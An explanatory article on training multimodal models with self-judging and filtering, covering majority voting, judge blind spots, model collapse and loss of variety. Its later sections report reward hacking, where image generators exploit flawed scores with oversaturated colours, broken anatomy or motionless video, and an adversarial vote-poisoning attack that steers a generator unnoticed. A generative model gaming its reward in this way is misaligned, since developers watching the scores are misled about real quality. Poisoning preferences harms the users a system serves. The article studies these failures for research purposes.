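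One of the filters compared in the study was self-judging. The model checked 16 times whether the picture matched the description, and kept the picture if most verdicts were positive. GPT-5.4 was used to estimate the share of sound pictures, which was about half before filtering. Self-judging raised that share more than any other filter for LLaVA-1.5-7B, but lowered it for Qwen3-VL-2B. Yet LLaVA was the weaker model overall, averaging 57% on the study's six benchmarks against Qwen's 69%.

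Taking a majority of 16 verdicts did not fix the problem with Qwen, which suggests that its errors were consistent. Qwen also can't have been favoring its own drawing style, because another model drew the pictures. The method is designed to find pictures that the model misreads, so it may be using the model to judge the pictures it perceives least accurately.

A different filter worked for all three models in the study. The model answered the original question about the new picture 16 times, and the filter kept the picture if at least one answer matched the known one. This raised the share of sound pictures from about 50% to over 65%. The filter still relied on the model to interpret the picture, but the known answer added information missing from the model's own verdict. Jiang and colleagues found that allowing more attempts tended to let in more bad pictures, presumably because a lucky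 guess became more likely.

### When the votes and the judge agree on a wrong answer

For questions with a definite answer, a model can check itself by answering repeatedly and seeing which answer is most common, or by judging each attempt. In *When Models Judge Themselves*, Wu, Shi and colleagues (2026) combined these methods to train Qwen2.5-VL-7B on math problems with pictures, without using the known answers. The judge was a frozen copy of the original model, so training could not make the judge worse.

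For each problem, the model made eight attempts. The judge gave each one a score from 0 to 1, with half of the weight on the answer, 30% on the reasoning and 20% on the use of the picture. Leaving aside a penalty for bad formatting, the reward was:

reward = share of attempts with the same answer × judge factor

The model then trained by reinforcement learning, which compares each attempt with the others for the same problem.

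With the published settings, the judge factor ranges only from 0.94 for the worst score to 1.03 for the best. Suppose four attempts give one answer and three give another. Each of the four gets at least 0.5 × 0.94 = 0.47, and each of the three gets at most 0.375 × 1.03 = 0.39. The judge can break ties and favour better reasoning among attempts that agree, but it can't overrule the most common answer.

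The table shows percent accuracy on two visual math tests. The last two columns give pass@10, the share of problems for which at least one of ten attempts was correct.

| Training signal | MathVision | DynaMath | MathVision, pass@10 | DynaMath, pass@10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 25.0 | 20.3 | 66 | 48 |
| Most common answer counts as correct | 27.5 | 21.4 | 58 | 37 |
| Share of attempts that agree | 25.2 | 20.5 | not given | not given |
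| Judge's score alone | 27.3 | 21.1 | not given | not given |
| Agreement and judge combined | 30.9 | 24.2 | 64 | 43 |
| Known answers | 29.1 | 23.8 | 63 | 43 |

Combining the two signals worked better than using either alone, which is surprising given how little the judge could change the reward. The combination also did about as well as training on the known answers, averaging 37.9% over five tests compared with 37.7%. Known answers had a small lead when the researchers used other training problems. The 1.8-point difference on MathVision is only about five problems, since that test has 304.

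The gains were smaller for a stronger model, Qwen3-VL-8B, which improved from 53.0% to 53.5% on MathVision and from 48.2% to 50.3% on DynaMath. Treating the most common answer as correct lowered its score on both tests.

Accuracy on a single attempt rose, but pass@10, the share of problems solved at least once in ten attempts, fell because the model concentrated on fewer answers. Training on known answers had almost the same effect, so self-judging isn't the only cause. Wu and colleagues attribute part of the loss to problems on which the votes and the judge favour the same wrong answer. Training then makes that answer more common, so the model has fewer chances to find the right one.

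In one such problem, four points divide the sides of a 9-foot square in the ratio 1:2, and the model must find the area of the quadrilateral they form. The correct answer is 45 square feet. The model answered 36 both before and after training.

In their measurements on a batch of geometry problems, the most common answer matched the judge's favourite 41.2% of the time before training and 73.8% afterwards. After training, the most common answer was correct on 48.6% of problems, so the two signals agreed on a wrong answer for at least 25% (73.8% minus 48.6%). If a developer had kept only the answers on which both signals agreed, at most two thirds of them would have been correct.

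Agreement rose by 33 points, but the accuracy of the most common answer rose by only 12. A developer with no labelled answers could mistake the whole rise in agreement for progress.

### Training a judge on its own verdicts

A model can also practise judging. In *Self-Improving VLM Judges Without Human Annotations*, Lin, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-3.2-11B to compare written answers about pictures, using only text the model had produced itself. The method depends on making pairs in which one answer is probably better.

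For descriptions and other long answers, the model wrote an answer and then a version of it with errors added, for example by turning modern skyscrapers into colonial buildings. The original counted as better. For questions with short answers, the model answered 16 times. If at least five answers were the same, the most common one counted as better than a randomly chosen alternative.

The model then judged each pair in both orders and explained its verdicts. Lin and colleagues kept the explanations only when the model chose the intended answer both times, and trained it on them. This is rejection sampling applied to the judge, with its verdicts as the candidates. They repeated the process for four rounds. The table gives the judge's accuracy in percent on parts of two benchmarks from the previous section.

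| Test | Before | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VL-RewardBench, general instructions | 29.7 | 39.8 | 45.3 | 42.5 | 50.3 |
| VL-RewardBench, invented details | 30.4 | 36.2 | 52.9 | 42.6 | 51.4 |
| VL-RewardBench, reasoning | 54.9 | 59.6 | 58.0 | 61.2 | 59.6 |
| Multimodal RewardBench, questions about pictures | 56.5 | 65.1 | 69.3 | 70.1 | 68.9 |
| Multimodal RewardBench, reasoning | 51.7 | 50.0 | 51.3 | 54.3 | 53.1 |
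| Multimodal RewardBench, safety | 31.7 | 28.9 | 30.4 | 30.7 | 32.9 |

The judge's overall accuracy rose from 38.3% to 53.8% on VL-RewardBench and from 49.9% to 53.9% on Multimodal RewardBench. It improved most at the kinds of comparison it had trained on, such as spotting invented details, which it learned from answers with deliberately altered details. It learned almost nothing about safety, and the researchers note that they had not asked the model to write harmful answers for training. Accuracy fell from 58% to 52% on captions for a more varied set of photographs.

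The share of the data that passed the filter grew from 19% to 43% over the four rounds. That alone would be weak evidence of improvement, because the filter checks the judge against labels that the same model helped to create. The benchmark scores and a blind comparison of 20 examples are better evidence. In the blind comparison, the later explanations were better in 55% of cases and the earlier ones in 10%.

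Lin and colleagues also built pairs from answers that matched or contradicted the dataset's answer key. Surprisingly, the judge trained on the majority-vote pairs did better than the one trained on these pairs, by 8.6% on average on VL-RewardBench's reasoning questions and by 9.5% on Multimodal RewardBench's questions about pictures.

The majority-vote set leads partly because more of its pairs passed the filter. When the researchers cut it to the size of the other set, its lead shrank but did not disappear. They suggest that a judge can pick a correct answer for bad reasons, such as its style. That could happen with either set, but it is probably more common when the model rarely reaches the right answer. Requiring five matching answers removes many of the problems that the model rarely solves. The result therefore supports training on problems within the model's reach, and a developer with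 an answer key could add the same requirement while still using the key.

### When self-judging adds something new

Self-judging can remove errors that the model makes when generating an image but detects when judging it, but it tends to preserve errors that come from a mistake affecting both generating and judging.

Suppose that 20 of 100 frog pictures are correct, 60 contain a slip, and 20 show toads, which the model can't tell from frogs. As its own judge, the model accepts 95% of the correct pictures, 5% of those with slips and 95% of those with toads. A cruder outside judge accepts 80% of the correct pictures and 30% of the wrong ones, whatever is wrong with them. On the first batch, the model's verdicts are right 77% of the time and the outside judge's 72%. If the generator learns to match each set of accepted pictures exactly, the two runs proceed as follows.

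| Round | Self-judging: correct | Self-judging: toads | Outside judge: correct | Outside judge: toads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 1 | 46% | 46% | 40% | 15% |
| 2 | 50% | 50% | 64% | 9% |
| 3 | 50% | 50% | 83% | 4% |

In the example, self-judging is ahead after one round and then stops improving, so a one-round comparison such as UniCorn's can't settle which judge is better for a longer run. The example favors the outside judge, because a real one would also miss some types of error, and these may overlap with the ones the generator misses if the two models are related. Self-judging is also subject to self-preference, which all 12 models showed in the captioning experiment by Koyama and colleagues.

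A developer can get more information out of the same model by changing its task. Breaking the prompt into questions and using probabilities helped in SILMM, but asking Qwen3-VL-2B the same question 16 times did not help.

Oh and colleagues introduced errors deliberately, rather than choosing the best and worst of several pictures for one prompt. They had the model draw one picture from the original prompt and another from an altered version, with an object swapped, replaced or removed. The altered prompt should make the second picture the worse match, so the label does not depend entirely on the model's verdict. The model still checked each pair and discarded it if the first picture scored below 0.6 or the second passed every question. This check removes pairs the model recognises as bad, but it would miss a picture of a toad that the model mistakes for a frog.

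For errors that the model can't detect, the developer needs another source of information, such as a known answer, a person, an unrelated model or, for a chart, the result of running the code that draws it. The labelled sample from the previous section can show where this is necessary. If the model catches most of the errors in the sample, it may be good enough to judge the first round. The developer should then keep a frozen copy as the judge, as Wu and colleagues did, so that retraining cannot damage the judge's ability to read pictures.

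## How the judge's errors become what the generator learns

Suppose 60% of a generator's frog pictures are good, 35% are visibly wrong, and 5% show a frog with five legs, which the judge takes for a normal frog. The judge accepts 90% of the good pictures, 10% of the visibly wrong ones and 95% of the five-legged ones. The five-legged frogs do slightly better than the good pictures, perhaps because the generator tends to add the extra leg in large, sharp close-ups. If the generator learns each kept set exactly, the first four rounds go like this:

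| Round | Kept set: good | Kept set: visibly wrong | Kept set: five legs | Pass rate | Share of wrong candidates accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 86.7% | 5.6% | 7.6% | 62.3% | 21% |
| 2 | 90.9% | 0.7% | 8.4% | 85.9% | 59% |
| 3 | 91.0% | 0.1% | 8.9% | 89.9% | 89% |
| 4 | 90.6% | 0.0% | 9.4% | 90.4% | 94% |

Quality peaks in round 3. After that, the filter has almost no visibly wrong pictures left to remove, and the slow increase in five-legged frogs starts to reduce the share of good pictures. The pass rate rises in every round, so a developer who watched only the judge's verdicts would think the generator was steadily improving.

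Each round multiplies the ratio of five-legged frogs to good pictures by 0.95/0.90, or about 1.056. The ratio starts at 5 to 60, so the five-legged frogs would outnumber the good pictures only after about 46 rounds, more than anyone is likely to run. The more practical problem is that the missed error limits the highest share of good pictures the process can reach. That limit depends on how common the error is at the start compared with good pictures. If only 20% of the first batch is good and 75% is visibly wrong, the same judge produces a peak of 77% good pictures, again in round 3.

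Best-of-K selection can spread the judge's errors much faster, because it amplifies small differences in score. Suppose the judge scores a typical good picture above 70% of the generator's outputs and a five-legged frog above 80%. With K = 8, one round then multiplies the ratio of five-legged frogs to good pictures by (0.8/0.7)⁷, or about 2.5.

The direction of the drift depends on a small difference between two acceptance rates. If the judge accepted 90% of the five-legged frogs, their share would level off at 7.7%, and if it accepted 85%, their share would eventually shrink. Telling a 95% acceptance rate from a 90% one with reasonable confidence takes more than 400 labelled pictures of each kind, so most developers will not know in advance which way the drift will go.

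The example also assumes that the judge rejects good pictures at random. If it always gave the same verdict on the same picture, the mix would stop changing after round 1.

### What the judge reports while quality falls

In the last column of the table, the share of wrong candidates that the judge accepts rises from 21% to 94%, although the judge never changes. The share rises because the generator stops making the errors the judge can catch but keeps making the ones it can't. A false-acceptance rate measured before the first round is therefore badly out of date by the second.

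More capable generators may also make errors that are harder to spot. *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots* tested this with language models on grade-school math, using GPT-4o mini as the judge without the answer key. The judge accepted 12% of the wrong answers from a model with 0.5 billion parameters and 55% of those from a model with 14 billion. None of these models had been self-trained, so self-training did not cause the difference.

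In the same study, GPT-4o mini judged answers from a 7-billion-parameter model. When it rejected an answer, a stronger model supplied a replacement, and the smaller model trained on the replacements. Over the run, the judge estimated that about 3% of the delivered answers were wrong. The real rate ranged from 14% to 32%, and the training was making the smaller model worse. The result shows that a judge can miss a large decline, but it is not evidence that rejection sampling makes models worse, because it comes from a single run in which the model trained on replacements for rejected answers.

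A simulation in the study came closer to rejection sampling. A simple classifier trained on both its accepted outputs and corrected rejects, and the judge approved everything in one region of the data. The real error rate of the delivered answers fell from 33% to 30%, while the judge's estimate stayed near 5%. Training on the corrected rejects alone lowered the real rate to 25%. Adding the accepted outputs made the result worse because the judge had accepted some wrong answers, and the classifier learned them as correct.

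False acceptances are also concentrated on hard prompts, as the arithmetic of selection predicts. In *Mining or Synthesis?*, human experts rechecked accepted math solutions and found that the share of wrong ones grew with the number of attempts the model had needed to get one accepted. Language models doing the same recheck underestimated the problem. A generator trained on such data gets less reliable examples for what it most needs to learn than for what it can already do, where most examples are correct.

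### Scattered errors and consistent errors

Some false acceptances take up space in the training set but do little other harm. In programming experiments by Zhou and colleagues, the gain from training was proportional to the share of correct programs in the set. A set that was 25% correct raised the success rate by 1.9 percentage points, about a quarter of the gain from a fully correct set. The wrong programs contributed roughly nothing and did not cancel out what the model learned from the correct ones.

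Those wrong programs were the model's own failed attempts at many different problems, so they presumably had little in common for the model to learn. The five-legged frogs all share the same fault. When a judge consistently accepts one kind of error, the generator can learn to reproduce it, whereas accepting a random tenth of all errors slows the generator's progress.

The same study used GPT-5.5 to grade finished video games, partly on their art, and this visual judge had a consistent weakness. Replacing plain coloured rectangles with free artwork multiplied the art score by 1.8 without any change to the game's code, and randomly chosen artwork raised it as much as artwork picked to suit the game. Art that has nothing to do with the game probably doesn't deserve a higher art score, though better art may. A developer who filtered games with this judge would be selecting partly for decoration.

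### Where repeated filtering leads

A judge can also be slightly wrong, for example by giving the highest scores to frogs that are a little too large. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) proves, for a simple type of model, that a generator trained repeatedly on the outputs such a judge accepts ends up at the centre of what the judge treats as correct.

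The simplest version of their argument involves a single number. Suppose real frogs are 8.0 cm long on average, with a standard deviation of 1 cm. A developer measures a few of them, gets an average of 7.4 cm, and builds a generator that produces lengths around 7.4 with the same spread. The judge accepts any length from 7.2 to 9.2 cm, a range centred on 8.2. After each round, the average of the accepted lengths becomes the generator's new average. With a very large sample in every round, the averages are:

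7.40 → 7.97 → 8.13 → 8.18 → 8.19 → … → 8.20

The generator is closest to the truth after one round, when it is off by 0.03 cm. It then moves past the truth and settles at 8.2 cm, the centre of the judge's range. Its error there is 0.2 cm, still smaller than the original 0.6 cm. But if the developer had started with an estimate of 7.9 cm, the same judge would have doubled the error, from 0.1 to 0.2 cm.

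A more selective judge moves the generator's average to the same value in fewer rounds. If the judge accepts only 7.7 to 8.7 cm, a range half as wide as the original, the average reaches 8.14 cm after one round and is within 0.01 cm of 8.20 cm after two.

If the judge has a lower limit but no upper limit, its accepted range has no centre for the generator to settle on. When the judge accepts every frog longer than 7.2 cm, the generator's average length goes from 7.40 to 8.08, 8.41, 8.63 and 8.78 cm, and it keeps growing ever more slowly. A judge that never rejects a picture for being too colourful could have a similar effect. This differs from the earlier result that a fixed threshold changes nothing after the first round, because that result assumed the generator could learn the kept set exactly. Here the generator always produces the full spread of lengths around its new average, so some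 frogs fall below the limit in every round, and discarding them raises the average again.

### When filtering helps and when it hurts

Yi and colleagues prove their main results for linear regression, in which a model predicts a number y by multiplying each feature in a list x by a weight and adding up the results. The generator has estimated weights, and the judge has its own weights, θ_c, which represent what it believes. The judge accepts a data point if

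|y − x·θ_c| ≤ r‖x‖ + σ_c

Here x·θ_c is the judge's prediction, ‖x‖ is the length of the vector x, and σ_c allows for noise. A smaller r makes the judge more selective. The judge's bias is the distance between its weights and the true weights.

Filtering reduces variance, meaning the chance error that comes from having little real data, because the judge removes points far from its own prediction. It also adds bias, because the judge's prediction is not quite right. Whether a round helps depends on which effect is larger. For the single-number version, the expected squared errors are

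before filtering: σ²/n₀

after one round: about σ² × [m₂/n₁ + m₁² + (m₂² + m₁m₃)/n₀]

Here σ is the standard deviation of the data, n₀ is the number of real measurements, and n₁ is the number of generated ones that the judge accepted. The three m values describe what the judge does to data that are already centred on the truth:

- m₁ is the number of standard deviations by which it shifts the average.
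- m₂ is the share of the variance that remains, which is always below 1.
- m₃ measures how lopsided the accepted data are.

If the judge's range is centred on the truth, m₁ and m₃ are zero, and with enough generated data filtering always helps.

For the judge that accepts 7.2 to 9.2 cm, m₁ is 0.14, m₂ is 0.29 and m₃ is 0.02. With unlimited generated data, the formula implies that one round improves the estimate on average only if the developer has measured fewer than about 45 real frogs, because an estimate from more frogs is already too accurate for this judge to improve. If filtering continues indefinitely, the limit drops to 25, because the final squared error is 0.2² = 0.04, which is also the average squared error from measuring 25 frogs.

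Over many rounds, the outcome depends on the judge's bias:

- **Unbiased judge:** the generator converges to the truth, provided that the number of accepted samples per round keeps growing. Even then, one round is not enough, because each round removes only part of the remaining error.
- **Mildly biased judge:** the generator improves at first, then levels off or gets worse.
- **Strongly biased judge:** the generator ends up worse than it started.

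Yi and colleagues consider the mildly biased case the most relevant in practice, which seems right for current multimodal judges. But the theory assumes a single correct set of weights, and an image prompt has many good answers. It also keeps the generator's spread fixed, so it leaves out the loss of variety covered in the next section.

### A test with handwritten digits

Yi and colleagues also ran the procedure on images. They trained a variational autoencoder, a small network that turns random numbers into pictures, on 500 real handwritten digits. Another small network, trained to tell real digits from generated ones, stood in for a multimodal judge. In each of 40 rounds, they kept the 10% of pictures of each digit that the judge scored as most real and retrained the generator on them.

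They measured the results with FID, the distance between generated and real images that Lee and colleagues also used. To calculate it, an image-recognition network called Inception converts every picture into a list of 2,048 numbers, or features. FID then compares the averages and the spreads of these features in the two sets. For a single feature, it would be

FID = (difference between the averages)² + (difference between the standard deviations)²

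The full version of FID also accounts for how the features vary together. A generator scores poorly if its pictures look wrong on average or are too similar to one another. But FID describes a whole set of pictures, so a rare error such as a fifth leg may hardly affect it. Inception learned from photographs, which makes it an odd choice for digits, but Yi and colleagues reached the same conclusions with a network trained on digits.

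The best run reached an FID of 21.17, compared with 17.56 for a generator trained on all 60,000 real digits. Retraining without a filter made the pictures much worse. The results depended heavily on the judge's quality. The strongest judge had been trained on all 60,000 digits, and with judges trained on fewer, the generator stopped improving early or even got worse.

The generator was initially trained on 500 real digits and its best judge on 60,000, so the judge could provide information that the generator lacked. When the generator also started with all 60,000, filtering no longer improved its FID, but it still prevented the collapse that happened without a filter. A judge's usefulness therefore depends on having information that the generator lacks, and a judge that improved an older generator may only keep a newer one from getting worse.

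A second measure, the negative evidence lower bound, estimates how poorly a model accounts for real digits it has not seen, so lower is better. It improved for the first 10 to 15 rounds and then got worse, reaching about 111 after 50 rounds, compared with 92 for the generator trained on all the real digits. FID kept improving in those later rounds. The judge rewarded digits that looked sharp and real, and the generator kept getting better at producing them while it got worse at accounting for real handwriting.

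### What image generators learn from flawed scores

Current image generators show similar effects with judges that people use in practice. In *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026) trained the image generator Janus-Pro with reinforcement learning, first using one score at a time and then a combination of two. They tracked its progress with eight measures, including the scores used for training, and inspected the pictures.

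With the preference model HPS, the generator learned to produce vivid backgrounds and oversaturated colours, and its pictures matched their prompts less well. Grounding DINO, an object detector that checks for the requested objects, led to plain scenes built around those objects, with less variety and realism. A multimodal model fine-tuned to judge whether a picture fits its prompt had much the same effect.

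Every score also led to pictures with broken structure, such as bent tennis rackets, duplicated limbs and a human body with a bear's head. To find out why, Hong and colleagues collected 202 pairs of pictures in which only one had such an artefact. HPS gave the higher score to the intact picture in only 108 pairs. A model that rates visual appeal gave the higher score to the damaged picture in 118. Grounding DINO gave both pictures the same score in 143 pairs, which makes sense, because a bent racket is still recognisable as a racket.

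Training on HPS and Grounding DINO together gave steadier and more balanced results, but the pictures were still oversaturated. Hong and colleagues say the training remained biased towards gains in HPS. The combination also could not fix the broken structure, because a second judge helps only with errors it can detect, and neither score reliably detects broken structure.

They therefore added an artefact detector. They prompted an ordinary vision-language model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, with a question about whether a picture contains unrealistic artefacts, and used the probability of "no" as the score. An automatic procedure improved the wording of the question using about 200 labelled pictures. The detector scored the sound picture higher in 161 of the 202 pairs, though the tuning on similar pictures gave it an advantage over the other scores.

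The table shows how the detector affected the 7-billion-parameter version of Janus-Pro. GPT-4o graded the pictures on a world-knowledge benchmark, and the scores here are out of 100.

| Trained on | Fit with the prompt | Realism | Visual appeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 43.4 | 54.7 | 55.3 |
| HPS | 41.6 | 47.5 | 65.3 |
| HPS and detector | 42.6 | 66.1 | 58.2 |
| Grounding DINO | 44.5 | 51.7 | 54.4 |
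| Grounding DINO and detector | 44.7 | 63.0 | 54.7 |
| HPS and Grounding DINO | 47.8 | 57.0 | 67.6 |
| HPS, Grounding DINO and detector | 47.8 | 64.7 | 58.8 |

Training on HPS alone made the pictures more appealing but less realistic than the untrained model's. Adding the detector raised realism by 8 to 19 points in these runs. It also reduced visual appeal in every run that used HPS, probably because the colours became less exaggerated. GPT-4o is a questionable grader of realism, since Parthasarathy and colleagues found that it could barely tell possible from impossible human bodies. Some of the gain in realism may therefore come from more natural colours rather than more accurate anatomy.

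Newer generators and larger preference models have not solved the problem. Ban, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards*, trained a preference model on about 5 million human votes and used it to train the generator FLUX.2-dev. The preference model's score kept rising while the real quality of the images levelled off and then fell. The faults they observed included unrequested garbled text and photorealism in pictures that should have been cartoons.

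The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) lists many other cases. Image generators rewarded for legible text have put gigantic lettering across the picture, and some video generators have learned to produce motionless clips. 3D generators sometimes give an object several front faces because their judges look at flat images. The survey attributes such failures to compressing many qualities into a single number, which gives very different outputs the same score.

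### What carries over to filtering

These image generators were trained with reinforcement learning, which can change a model more than a few rounds of filtering can. Hong and colleagues trained for about 3,000 steps, during which the generator could keep moving towards whatever scored well. Keeping the best of 8 pictures makes any picture at most eight times as likely per round, so two or three rounds should produce milder versions of the same faults.

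Filtering should change the generator in a similar direction. A filter that uses HPS will tend to keep the more colourful candidates, and training on them will make such pictures more common. Lee and colleagues saw oversaturated images after training on score-weighted samples, without any reinforcement learning. The test with 202 pairs applies directly to filters because it didn't involve training the generator. If Grounding DINO gives a bent racket and a straight one the same score, no threshold on that score can separate them.

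Filtering has an advantage when a judge is too strict. Zhou and colleagues repeated their programming experiment with GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that compares several attempts at the same problem. When the checker wrongly rejected a quarter of the correct programs, the algorithm trained the model away from solutions that worked. The model's attempts during training scored 0.61 on an accurate check, compared with 0.70 when the checker made no mistakes. With filtering, a wrongly rejected program is just left out of the training data, and withholding even three quarters of the correct programs had made no measurable difference. A developer who filters can therefore use an overcautious artefact detector and sample more candidates to replace the good ones it rejects.

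Ban and colleagues had to be more careful because they used reinforcement learning. If a detector's score is added to the total, the generator can raise the total by producing whatever the detector scores highly, so they used theirs only as a veto. When the detector finds a known fault, it cancels any positive preference score, but a picture without the fault gets no bonus. Excessive realism is easier to see by comparison, so the detector checks for it by comparing the new picture with one the original generator drew for the same prompt. With this and several other changes, FLUX.2-dev gained 69 points on a public leaderboard, which means people would prefer the new version to the old one about 60% of the time.

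In rejection sampling, such a veto is one more pass-or-fail test and needs no special formula. It also misses some types of error. The detector built by Hong and colleagues was wrong or undecided on about a fifth of the pairs, and repeated filtering would favour the artefacts that both it and the main judge miss.

### Deliberately corrupted preferences

People can also introduce errors on purpose. Many preference models learn from public votes, which competitors and pranksters can cast too. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (Wei and Zhang, 2025) extends the model by Ferbach and colleagues, in which users choose their favourite from K pictures, to the case where a share φ of the users is malicious.

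Let r be the score that honest users give a picture and s the score that malicious users act on. For a very large K, their formula for the new distribution implies that one round changes the average of e^r by

(1 − φ) × variance(e^r) / average(e^r) + φ × covariance(e^r, e^s) / average(e^s)

The first term is the honest users' contribution, and it is never negative. The second depends on the covariance between the two groups' tastes. If malicious users like roughly what honest users like, the covariance is positive and the generator still improves. If their votes are unrelated to honest users' tastes, the covariance is zero and they only slow the improvement. If they favour what honest users dislike, the covariance is negative, and with enough influence they can reverse the improvement. The formula also applies to an honest judge with a consistent flaw, because it doesn't depend on why the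 votes are wrong.

Wei and Zhang tested this with a diffusion model trained on small photographs of ten kinds of object. The simulated users liked aeroplanes best, then cars, and so on down to trucks. In each round, the model generated 50,000 pictures and retrained on 25,000 selected from them. When the users' preferences were honest, the model produced more and more aeroplanes.

The researchers then reversed 20% of the preference pairs, choosing the ones that would do the most damage, and the model ended up producing mostly the three least popular kinds of object. When they reversed a random 20% instead, the model still drew a fair number of aeroplanes and cars, although the results varied considerably from run to run. Adding real photographs moved the output towards the real mix of objects but did not restore what the users preferred.

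Attacks like this are hard to notice. The attack limits how far the corrupted preferences depart from the honest ones, so the altered votes do not stand out. Ban and colleagues removed careless voters before training their preference model, which should reduce random errors but may not catch someone who votes carefully for the wrong pictures. In Wei and Zhang's experiment, the pictures did not get noticeably worse, so checking their quality would not have revealed the attack.

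## How repeated selection narrows what the model produces

Even a judge that never accepts a bad picture can make a generator's output less varied. Suppose a generator produces photographs and watercolours of frogs that are equally good, but the judge scores the photographs slightly higher. Each round keeps a few more photographs than watercolours, and after enough rounds the watercolours are almost gone.

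Selection also shifts the training data toward easy prompts. A generator succeeds more often on these than on hard ones, so they supply most of the kept examples. The generator then gets less training on the hard prompts, where it most needs to improve.

### Drift towards what the judge scores highly

In the model by Ferbach and colleagues, a picture's chance of selection is proportional to e^score. When K is very large, one round has a simple effect:

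new probability of y = old probability of y × e^(score of y) / average of e^score

Dividing by the average makes the probabilities add up to one. Each round multiplies by e^score again, so after t rounds the probability of y is proportional to its original probability × e^(t × score).

Preference training leads to the same expression. In its standard form, it maximises

average score − β × KL(new generator, original generator)

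where β sets the penalty for moving away from the original generator. The best solution makes the probability of y proportional to its original probability × e^(score/β). In this model, t rounds of selection therefore give the same generator as preference training with β = 1/t. Ten rounds correspond to a penalty of 0.1, and each further round weakens the tie to the original. A developer who picks a number of rounds is also picking a penalty, whether or not they think of it that way.

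In the frog example, suppose photographs and watercolours each start as half of the output, and a photograph scores 0.2 points more than a watercolour. This is a weak preference, since the judge would pick the photograph 55% of the time in a direct comparison. Each round multiplies the ratio of photographs to watercolours by e^0.2, or about 1.22, so photographs make up 55% of the output after one round, 65% after three and 88% after ten. Choosing from fewer candidates slows the drift, with photographs reaching about 85% after ten rounds when K = 8 and 73% when K = 2.

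Best-of-K selection always takes the highest-scoring candidate, so its effect on the mix of styles depends on how much average scores differ between styles, compared with the spread of scores within each style. If scores within each style have a standard deviation of 1, and photographs average 0.2 points higher than watercolours, taking the best of 8 raises the share of photographs to 57%, 62% and 65% over three rounds. If scores within each style hardly vary, the same 0.2-point difference means that a watercolour is almost never selected unless all eight candidates are watercolours. When the two styles are equally common, that happens once in 256 batches, so a single round nearly eliminates watercolours.

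Ferbach and colleagues also prove that selection uses up the variation it depends on. For any K,

new average of e^score ≥ old average + (K − 1)/K × variance(e^score) / e^(highest score)

The more the scores vary, the larger the guaranteed improvement. Over many rounds, the variance shrinks to zero and the improvement stops. In the frog example with a large K, the average of e^score rises by 0.011 in the first round but by only 0.004 in the eleventh. The generator ends up producing only the outputs that tie for the highest score, in the same relative proportions as at the start. Two styles with equal scores would both remain, but a real judge is unlikely to score two styles exactly equally over thousands of pictures.

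### Ten rounds with a small classifier as judge

Ferbach and colleagues tested the theory on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten equally common classes. In each round, their generator produced 50,000 pictures, the simulated choices reduced these to 2,500, and the generator trained only on those. In one experiment, each picture's score was five times a classifier's estimate of the probability that it showed an aeroplane. Over ten rounds the output collapsed to aeroplanes, as expected, because the score rewarded nothing else.

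The other experiment is more worrying. Its score depended on how confident the classifier was in its best guess, whatever the class. The score was not designed to favour any class, but the mix of classes became increasingly uneven, presumably because the classifier is more confident about some classes than others. A developer who keeps pictures that clearly show a frog could lose misty lakes and half-hidden frogs in the same way. When the researchers mixed real photographs into the training data, the classes stayed roughly balanced.

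The judge in these runs was VGG11, a small classifier that labels about 92% of test photographs correctly. The experiments therefore illustrate the mechanism, but they don't show how fast a vision-language model would narrow a generator's output. The theory assumes perfect learning, so a real generator should drift more slowly.

### Judges with different preferences

Selecting with two scores that rank different outputs highest can, in theory, stop the drift. In *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse*, Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues (2026) study a loop that randomly chooses one of two scores for each batch of candidates and uses it to select the winner. They prove that the generator can keep producing each score's top-rated outputs indefinitely.

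The guarantee depends on how strongly the scores disagree. If each score is used for half the selections and rates its own top outputs three points above the other's, each of the two kinds of output keeps between 47% and 53% of the total in the long run. With a one-point difference, the guaranteed range widens to between 21% and 79%, and with a difference of 0.2 points there is no guarantee. The proof assumes that the share of all other outputs keeps shrinking. The paper illustrates the result with points scattered around two centres, which is much simpler than image generation.

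The judge needs to be drawn separately for each prompt, not once per round. Suppose watercolours have become rare, one judge favours them by 0.2 points, and the other favours photographs by the same amount. If each judge picks for half of the prompts, the share of watercolours grows by a factor of (e^0.2 + e^−0.2)/2, or about 2% per round. If the judges alternate rounds, the share rises by a factor of e^0.2 and then falls by the same factor, so watercolours stay rare. Adding the two scores doesn't help either, because both styles then get the same total.

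Drift can also reinforce itself if the judge's preferences change along with the output. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (Wei, Xie and colleagues, 2026) analyses this case for human users and shows that training only on selected outputs drives the system towards a single output that had an advantage at the start. A model that judges itself and retrains in every round could create a similar feedback loop, unless a frozen copy does the judging.

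### Easy prompts crowd out hard ones

The second process can occur even if the judge is unbiased. If the developer keeps every accepted answer and the filter is accurate, a question the model gets right 90% of the time supplies nine times as many examples as one it gets right 10% of the time.

In *Counteracting Matthew Effect in Self-Improvement of LVLMs through Head-Tail Re-balancing*, Guo, Xi and colleagues (2025) followed this process through five rounds with two vision-language models, Qwen2-VL-7B and InternVL2.5-4B. They used 7,980 math problems with pictures and filtered the models' answers with an answer key instead of a judge, keeping every answer whose final result was correct. They restarted training from the original model in each round.

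Sampling more answers helped only at the beginning. After one round, the Qwen model scored 3.9 points higher with K = 16 sampled answers than with K = 4, but after five rounds it scored 0.4 points lower. For every K tested, accuracy rose quickly and then levelled off or declined.

Most of the kept answers came from easy questions. Guo and colleagues had sorted the questions into five difficulty levels, and the original data was fairly balanced across them. With K = 16, the easiest level supplied 51.1% of the Qwen model's correct answers and the hardest 1.5%. In a run with K = 4, the share of the training set made up of questions that the model answered correctly all four times grew over the rounds, while the share it answered correctly only once shrank.

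Part of this shift reflects real improvement, because a question that goes from two correct answers to four joins the group the model has mastered. The change in answer length is a clearer sign of trouble. On the hardest questions, the average answer shrank by 56.5% over the five rounds, to 136 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). Harder questions had longer answers in the first round, but by the fifth, the hardest questions had the shortest answers. Answers to the easiest questions hardly changed in length.

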